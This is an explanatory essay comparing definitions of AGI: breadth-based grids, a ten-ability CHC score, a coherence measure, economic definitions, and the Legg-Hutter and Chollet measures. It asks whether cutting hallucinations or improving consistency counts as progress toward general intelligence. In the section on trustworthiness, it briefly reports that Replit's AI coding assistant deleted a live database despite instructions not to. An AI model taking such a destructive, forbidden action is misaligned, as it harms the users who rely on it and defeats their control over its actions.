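# Definitions of AGI, and Whether More Reliable Machine Learning Is Progress Toward General Intelligence

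## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above roughly human level. Researchers don't agree on an exact definition, and the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. They also disagree about which improvements lead toward AGI. Some think building human knowledge into a system is progress, some think making a system more reliable is, and others think neither has much to do with generality.

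Suppose a company asks its chatbot 100 factual questions. The chatbot answers 40 correctly, declines to answer 20, and gives false answers to the other 40. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, because the chatbot presented them as fact when it could have said it did not know. The company then releases a new version that still answers 40 correctly but declines 40 and hallucinates on 20, half as many as before. People disagree about whether this greater dependability brings the chatbot any closer to AGI.

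OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar real case, comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would favor o4-mini, even though gpt-5-thinking-mini made almost two thirds fewer errors and was right on about 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with about 24% for o4-mini.

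Both are language models, which are made with machine learning. In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so the engineers do not write the program's rules themselves. A language model learns in this way to predict the next word of a text, and most chatbots are language models with further training for conversation. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as changing code, querying a database or placing an order, over many steps toward a goal that a person has set.

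SimpleQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks differ in what they reward. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built one from 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test how much a model can recall and how well it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, reissued it in October 2026 without the questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

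### The history of the name

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal, as Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) recounts. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland added the word "general" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can take in general knowledge and reason from it, and that could serve almost anywhere that industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. These systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud also assumed that they would be more dependable than people, because people get tired, go home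 and make mistakes, while a computer could reason its way to a solution without distraction.

The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's use of it. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which seemed likely to cause offence. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's use only some years later.

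A rival term, "strong AI", was already in use, but the editors objected that it implied all existing AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess computer like Deep Blue. They also objected that philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. They liked that "general" recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

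The new name also set a group of people apart. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes the pioneers as a dissident community that had held out through the 1990s, a low point for the field, when anyone who talked of building thinking machines risked being taken for a crank. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that this body of work had never had a name, and that its distinguishing feature was the explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. At the front of the book, they quoted a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". "AGI" therefore began as the name of an ambition, and its users did not need to say at what point a machine would qualify, because no machine was close.

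### Why the arguments grow as systems come closer

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared defining AGI to choosing a destination on a drive to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is specific enough when you are on the other side of the country, but near the end of the trip you have to decide between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point to TRT World, saying that differences between definitions mattered little when AGI was far off, but that closer in, "details of the terrain come into view".

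Distance is only part of the explanation, because AI has also improved unevenly. Toner, an AI policy researcher who argued in 2026 for giving up the term AGI, points out that systems are far above people at some things and far below them at others, so a system may meet one definition years before it meets the next. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the choice between them would have mattered little. By early 2026 serious people had announced on at least three occasions that AGI was here, while others still put it a decade or more away. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that the two camps often argue from overlapping evidence. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026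 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* is more sceptical than Irving, whose travellers are at least heading for a real place. It argues that if AGI were so momentous, its arrival should be obvious however the term is defined. Since it is not obvious, the essay concludes that the nature and effects of AI systems do not change sharply at the threshold, wherever one draws it. On either view, one can still ask whether a system has come *closer* to AGI, but the answer depends on the definition. A definition that leaves out dependability could be met long before one that requires it.

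### Generality and performance level

Generality is the range of tasks and situations that a system can handle. Performance level is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models could barely hold a conversation, but they could produce some sort of poem, translation or line of code on request. Musser uses these examples to argue that generality and level of intelligence are independent, and that public discussion of AGI has lately blurred the two. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further, concluding that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general, even though they performed poorly.

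*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) uses the two dimensions as the rows and columns of a table. In the version reprinted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), calculator software is in the narrow column at level 0, which means it is not AI. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, is in the general column at level 1, "Emerging", which covers systems equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.

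Reliability alone does not make a system general. A calculator is about as dependable as a machine can be, but making it more dependable would not enable it to translate a sentence.

But the two dimensions are less independent than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues measure generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Suppose the target is 90% success, and a system attempts 100 kinds of task. It succeeds 95% of the time on 40 of them, 85% on another 30, and rarely on the rest, so its range is 40. If a new version adds six percentage points to the middle group, the range jumps to 70, although the system attempts no new kinds of task. The same improvement can count as greater generality or only as better performance, depending on where the target is set.

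### Accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system gets right. An agent that completes 80 out of 100 customer requests has an accuracy of 80%.

Reliability concerns how the successes and failures fall: how consistently the system succeeds, how well it withstands small changes, and how well it can tell when it will fail. Take two agents, each with an accuracy of 80%. One completes the same 80 requests every time and fails the same 20. The other has an 80% chance on every request, every time. The owner of the first can learn which requests to pass to a human clerk; the owner of the second has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, express the difference in a formula. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute

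consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

For the first agent, *p* is always 1 or 0, so every task contributes 1 and the agent's consistency is 1, the maximum. For the second, *p* is 0.8 on every task, so its consistency is (0.6)², or 0.36. An agent that failed every request on every attempt would also score 1, because the measure is meant to describe reliability separately from ability.

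In their scheme, reliability includes consistency and robustness. An agent that can carry out "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" lacks robustness. They also measure predictability, which includes calibration, or how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. OpenAI's newer model improved in roughly this respect, since it abstained more often when it would have been wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that evaluators should examine an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as the final result.

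Trustworthiness is broader than reliability, because a trustworthy system is also honest and stays within its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit, a coding company whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An assistant might finish its coding tasks every time and still do this. Rabanser and colleagues score broken constraints and the resulting harm under a fourth heading, safety. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would get an excellent average score.

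### Three senses of "counts as progress"

Someone who calls the halved hallucination rate progress toward AGI could mean that it is progress *by definition*. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, defines AGI as a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least match a human's, and reports that Goertzel and Legg both accepted the definition. If AGI means this, a system as versatile as a person but much less reliable is not yet AGI, and reducing its hallucinations closes part of the gap. This follows from the definition and needs no experiment. Once the system is as reliable as a person, though, further gains in reliability bring it no closer to meeting the definition, and any shortfall in flexibility remains.

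Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to use the term in a similar way. Analytics India Magazine reports that he was discussing chatbots that make mistakes in school mathematics and simple counting when he said this "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". His complaint is partly about reliability, because the answers are sensitive to how a question is phrased, and partly about uneven skill across tasks, which a system could show even if it gave identical results on every run.

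A gain can also count *as a cause*, if it lets a system do work it couldn't do before. An agent that invents a fact early in a long job may spoil the rest of the job. If it instead detects that the fact is missing, it can look the fact up and carry on. Whether this widens what agents can do is an empirical question, and the natural test is to raise reliability, hold other things fixed and see which new tasks agents can complete. The chatbot in the opening case would not show this effect, because each of its questions stands alone, but the same model inside an agent might.

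Or the gain may count *as evidence*. A doctor can take a falling temperature as a sign that an infection is probably receding, even though lowering the temperature with an ice bath would cure nothing. Similarly, hallucinations may become rarer because a model understands the world better, which should also improve its performance on other tasks, or because its developer trained it to decline more questions. OpenAI's figures favour the second explanation, since declined questions rose from 1% to 52% and right answers did not rise. But if the newer model had been o4-mini with random refusals added, it would have answered only about 12% of all questions correctly, and it answered 22% correctly. It mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, so it had some ability to detect its own ignorance. The figures don't show how far that ability extends beyond factual questions.

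One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two. Suppose a developer adds a filter to a chatbot that blocks every statement it cannot match to an encyclopedia. Someone who shares Marcus's definition should grant that the product has moved closer to AGI in one respect, but can still deny that the filter makes anything new possible or reveals anything about the underlying model. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work, with no separate clause about reliability. Someone who uses that definition may welcome the filter only as a cause of progress, because agents will now finish jobs they used to ruin, while learning nothing from it about what the model could already do. A third person might care only about breadth and regard hallucination as a symptom. That person would see an unforced drop in the hallucination rate as a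 good sign about the model's general abilities, but would think the filter suppresses the symptom without improving those abilities.

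## Definitions that ask how many tasks a system can do, and how well

One family of definitions counts a machine as AGI when it can do enough of the mental tasks people can do, and do them well enough. Four such definitions dominate the discussion, and they disagree mostly about how well the machine must perform. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set the standard low enough that the chatbots of 2023 met it, while OpenAI's charter sets it above human performance. Two scoring schemes, one from Google DeepMind and one from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also grade systems that fall short of the standard. How much credit a system gets for becoming more reliable depends largely on how high the standard is and whether it is a single threshold or a graded scale.

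### Breadth alone

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. These models could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages, handle more than one medium and learn a new task from a few examples or none. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented court cases and scholarly citations, absorbed biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They still considered the models general intelligences, and noted that people often have such flaws too.

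Agüera y Arcas has since explained why language should bring generality. As Musser reports, he grants that language models are trained on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but argues that doing it well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. In humans, language is a separate faculty, so people who lose it through brain damage may still play chess, do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, so one can ask them to do an unlimited range of tasks.

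Gary Marcus disagreed at once. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) places the claim in a long line of breathless predictions, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision. Two AGI pioneers also reject it. Ben Goertzel told Musser that even OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. François Chollet made that kind of efficient learning the basis of a separate definition. Still, the claim has gained supporters. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four academics at its San Diego campus argue that AGI has arrived.

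None of these objections depends on hallucination. If breadth is all that AGI requires, eliminating hallucination would improve a system that was already an AGI, so it would not be progress toward AGI.

### Breadth and depth on a grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that breadth has to come with some measure of performance. A model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count. Their grid therefore grades narrow and general systems on the same five levels of performance above "No AI".

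| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
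| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at a few. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it.

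Reliability affects a system's rating mainly through the performance levels. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics and tasks involving factuality. A model that stopped hallucinating would move up on the factual tasks, but its overall rating would rise only if it then performed most tasks at a higher level. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 an Expert narrow system because it drew better than most people can. Occasional errors, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible lettering, kept it from Virtuoso.

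One part of reliability counts toward breadth. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask a human for clarification or help as a "metacognitive" ability, alongside learning new tasks, and call such abilities prerequisites for generality. On their account, an agent that learned to recognise the tasks it was about to fail, and passed them to someone else, would therefore become more general even if it got no better at those tasks.

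It is hard to say how much more general one system is than another, because the grid has no agreed tests. Its designers do not specify which tasks count, whether some are compulsory, or what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also uneven across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent. They declined to propose a benchmark, saying the job was too complex and needed many outside views, and asked for a "living" one to which testers could keep adding tasks. Aguilera Briones objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that, without a fixed procedure for revisions, the laboratory that wrote the scheme can revise it at its discretion.

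Another objection is that the grid has only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer five grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their grades depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered, while Morris and colleagues vary the standard an agent must meet across tasks. The finer scale would register smaller gains in breadth, but someone would still have to decide how reliable an agent must be before it has "mastered" a task.

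### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply the list of tasks that the grid lacks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities, and take their list from the psychology of human intelligence.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, grew out of more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different mental tests and used statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the theory places a general ability at the top. The next level has broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and the level below that has dozens of narrow ones, such as repeating a string of digits. Almost all the major IQ tests given one-on-one have moved toward this structure since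 the late 1990s.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is AGI.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
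| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, reading other minds, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for later sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and names quickly; avoiding hallucinations | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
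| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Under this scheme, GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in storage, retrieval or speed, so none of the 30 points were for fewer hallucinations.

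The zeros for storage come from tests that most people would find easy. In one, a tester introduces a few fictional characters, gives the system 48 hours' worth of other experience, then opens a new session and asks which character was the botanist. In others, the system has to recall a phone number or the plot of a short story. Neither model had any appreciable ability to retain new information in this way.

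People apply the scheme by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so anyone can grade a new system and publish the result. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which scored 57, is a model from 2025, and later systems could score very differently.

### Search tools and long prompts

A chatbot with a search engine makes fewer factual errors, and a chatbot that can take in a whole codebase at once seems to remember the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses something it does well to compensate for something it can barely do.

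In their view, search masks two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall facts from its training, so it looks them up. It also has no memory of its own that it can update with private conversations and past work, and a database of documents does not provide one. Long prompts similarly substitute for long-term storage. They work for an afternoon's task, but they require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and are inadequate for jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

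Testers must therefore switch off external tools when they measure recall, memory storage and hallucination. If a company halves its chatbot's errors by adding search, the product becomes more reliable, but the underlying model gets no points for it. The rule makes sense for measuring what the model can do by itself, but less sense to an employer, who buys the model and the search engine together and may not care which one supplied the answer.

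### What a complete cure for hallucination would earn

Retrieval has 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-5 scored 4 and 0, respectively. If its developers eliminated its hallucinations without using search and changed nothing else, its retrieval score would rise from 4 to 8 and its total from 57 to 61.

The scheme also gives four points for transcribing speech as well as a person does, in quiet and in noise. Four points is not much for a fault that chatbot users complain about so often, and the low weight is a little surprising because Marcus, whose own definition puts reliability beside resourcefulness, is one of the paper's 33 authors. Some of the other tests do require robustness. For example, graders should rephrase questions to check that a system has not memorised the answers. But an agent that succeeds on the same 80 requests every time scores no higher than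 one that succeeds on a random 80 each time.

The pass mark makes partial reductions in hallucination worth even less. To earn the 4 points, a system must hallucinate on less than 5% of SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared its two models, and the scoring rules list no partial credit. OpenAI's reduction in wrong answers from 75% to 26% would therefore have earned no points, and a further reduction to 4% would have earned all 4.

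The test also doesn't require the model to know more, since a model that declined every question would hallucinate on none. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a test of this kind as necessary but not sufficient, so a sensible grader could refuse to give that model the points. But there would be a good case for giving them to a model that merely declined far more often than GPT-5.

### Equal weights and human tests

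Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 points and musical judgment 1, and these weights are open to question. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that any total needs weights, that theirs are one choice among many, and that weighting the ten abilities equally favours breadth. This is a fair defence of having weights, but it gives little reason to trust the exact total. If the two long-term memory abilities counted double and the total were rescaled to 100, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 51, and eliminating hallucination would add nearly 7 points instead of 4.

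A deeper objection is that the tests were built for people. CHC describes how abilities vary among humans, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that traditional intelligence tests might not measure the same thing in a computer, or anything that matters outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have to base the list on. They concede that their examples assume English, that the knowledge questions are selective, and that they deliberately left out bodily skills. They also depart from the human model in places. For example, they give points for generating images, which they regard as a usable sign of imagination, although people need tools such as pencils or software to do it.

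*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities, makes the opposite criticism, in effect that the tests are not human enough. It names the work of Hendrycks and colleagues among recent attempts and finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Either way, a gap of a few points between two systems means little without their scores on each ability.

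### Penalising an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that their own total could mislead, because a system could score 90 points with zero for long-term memory storage and so have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. Their total does not reflect this limit, because a gain in hearing fully makes up for an equal loss in memory.

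Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the sum with a family of averages. Write each ability's score as a fraction of 1, so that 40% becomes 0.4, and call the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀. Then

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At *p* = 0 the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce further. With two abilities, at 100% and 25%, the three averages are 62.5%, 50% and 40%. Two abilities at 62.5% each would average 62.5% in all three cases.

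Fourati does not pick one value of *p*. The final score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The example below starts from GPT-5's ordinary total of 58, which comes from the earlier set of results Fourati used. The first row gives the published figures, and the others are calculated from the formula. In the second row, fixing hallucinations doubles retrieval from 40% to 80%. In the third, hallucinations are unchanged and long-term storage rises from 0 to 30%, a change that Fourati also simulates for an imaginary successor to GPT-5.

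| GPT-5's profile | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| Hallucinations cured | 62 | 17 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Storage raised to 30% | 61 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Both | 65 | 59 | 54 | 59 |

With storage at zero, the cure adds less than 2 points. Partly repairing storage adds about 31 points, although it raises the ordinary average by less than the cure does. Once storage is at 30%, the same cure adds about 4 points, because the worst bottleneck no longer cancels out the gain.

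These numbers are sensitive to how zeros are handled and where imbalance is penalised. A single true zero would make M(*p*) zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's score of 16 at *p* = 0 depends on that replacement, and a value a hundred times smaller would give about 10. Fourati's main score penalises imbalance between the ten abilities but takes the score for each ability as given. When he also applies a weighted geometric mean within retrieval, GPT-5's zero for hallucinations cancels out its fluency and leaves it with a retrieval score of 0.3%. Under this method, eliminating hallucinations would raise that score to about 79%.

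Fourati defends the stricter coherence score by noting that it is closer than the plain average to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is near the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is near its 6% on another test. But this compares only two models, and the percentages measure different things, so it is weak evidence that the penalty is the right one. The engine argument is better, that a mind with no lasting memory is limited in ways no other skill can offset. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and suggests publishing the plain average next to the coherence score. He has also scored newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but on 17 benchmarks rather than the ten abilities.

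### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile, while they think their Competent level fits many older definitions. They like that OpenAI's definition ignores how a system works inside and that money offers a measure of performance. But they point out that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no clear price. They also object that a system may be able to do a job but produce no economic value because law, ethics or custom prevents its use. They would rather judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it is allowed to do it.

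In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not say what AGI is. Altman does write that OpenAI aims for its services to let users "reliably" accomplish more and more valuable tasks.

Profit is a cruder measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. They prefer a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Profit is an especially poor measure of reliability gains, since it could also rise if a company raised its prices or advertised more.

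### The reward for reliability alone

Suppose a system becomes more dependable while its knowledge and the range of tasks it attempts stay the same. What it earns varies widely.

| Definition | What counts | What a pure reliability gain earns |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth | Nothing, since the models were already AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Breadth, at a given percentile of skilled adults | A higher level if enough tasks cross the line; some credit toward breadth for knowing when to ask for help |
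| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities, added up | 4 points out of 100 for ending hallucinations without tools; nothing for consistency as such |
| Fourati | The same abilities, with a penalty for imbalance | Less than 2 points while storage is at zero; about 4 with storage at 30% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most paid work | No fixed amount: it depends on how much work the system can now take over |

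The economic definition doesn't mention reliability, but reliability can matter most under this definition because checking unreliable work costs money. The two agents with 80% accuracy described earlier illustrate this. One fails on the same 20 requests out of 100 every time, and the other fails at random. A clerk needs 10 minutes to handle a request by hand, or 1,000 minutes for all 100. If the failures are random, the clerk has to check every answer, at 4 minutes each, and then redo 20 of them, which takes 600 minutes and saves 400. If the clerk knows in advance which 20 will fail, handling only those takes 200 minutes and saves 800. The predictable agent is therefore worth twice as much at the same accuracy. It also comes closer to the charter's "highly autonomous", since it handles 80 requests without supervision.

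How much time predictability saves depends on how long it takes to check the answers. If the clerk could check each answer in ten seconds, the unpredictable agent would save about 783 minutes, and making it predictable would save only 17 more. Software with good automatic tests is closer to this case, while legal advice is closer to the first case.

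## Definitions that ask how well a system learns what is new

A system can have every skill on a list because its developers prepared it for that list. Two definitions are meant to avoid this problem by measuring how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds up a system's success in every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) divides a system's success at new tasks by the knowledge and practice it needed. Built-in knowledge can raise a system's score on the first measure and lower it on the second, and consistency alone does little to raise either score.

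### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can take this form. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

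They then define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the score. π is the agent, represented by its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

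K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under these weights, agents that assume the simpler pattern score higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)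 supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

A system that is good at only one task scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess but very little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because such a learner can exploit simple patterns in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

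Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest one requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can distinguish the two. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

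They suggest approximating Υ by generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The AGI Society lists a related proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe for a test that generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different speeds and levels.

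### Consistency in familiar environments

Because V is an average, it doesn't depend on how an agent's successes and failures are distributed. In an environment made up of customer requests, the two agents with 80% accuracy from earlier would have the same V, and making the erratic one as predictable as the other would not change its universal intelligence. The ability to tell when it is about to fail would also not raise an agent's V, unless the environment rewards stopping or asking for help.

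If greater dependability raises the average, the score rises too. An agent that improves from 0.8 to 0.95 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits adds 0.15 × 2^(−10), or about 0.00015, to its score. If it instead goes from complete failure to perfection in a new environment of 20 bits, it adds 2^(−20), or about 0.000001. The improvement in the familiar environment therefore adds about 150 times as much as mastering the new one. An agent that could learn a whole class of 20-bit environments might still gain more, because there can be a great many of them. But even under this very broad definition, a small gain in accuracy can raise the score more than a new ability does.

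Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it performs across many environments, regardless of how it works internally. Hand-written rules therefore count for as much as learning if they earn the same reward. But nobody can write rules for every environment, which limits how far a developer could get this way. An agent with a good general method of learning does not need separate rules for each environment, and the faster it learns, the less reward it misses while learning.

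### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet thinks one has to look at where the success came from. On his definition, intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, at tasks that involve some uncertainty. In simplified form,

intelligence = the average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

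Chollet measures everything except skill against the shortest program that would do the task well enough. Built-in knowledge is the share of that program that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant information from training that is new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. This difficulty is zero if the final test requires no adaptation. The full formula also weights each task by its value to whoever is measuring and by the chance that training succeeds.

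Suppose two programs each send 90% of a shop's emails to the right department. An engineer wrote all the rules for the first, and the second learned to sort from ten examples. Say the shortest program that sorts this well is 1,000 bits long. The engineer's rules contain all 1,000 bits. The learner starts with the equivalent of 100 bits, gets 40 from each example, and has to make up the remaining 500 by generalising. The third row of the table adds a program that trained on so many emails that the test contains nothing new to it.

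| Program | Skill | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten examples | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Examples of every kind of email | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

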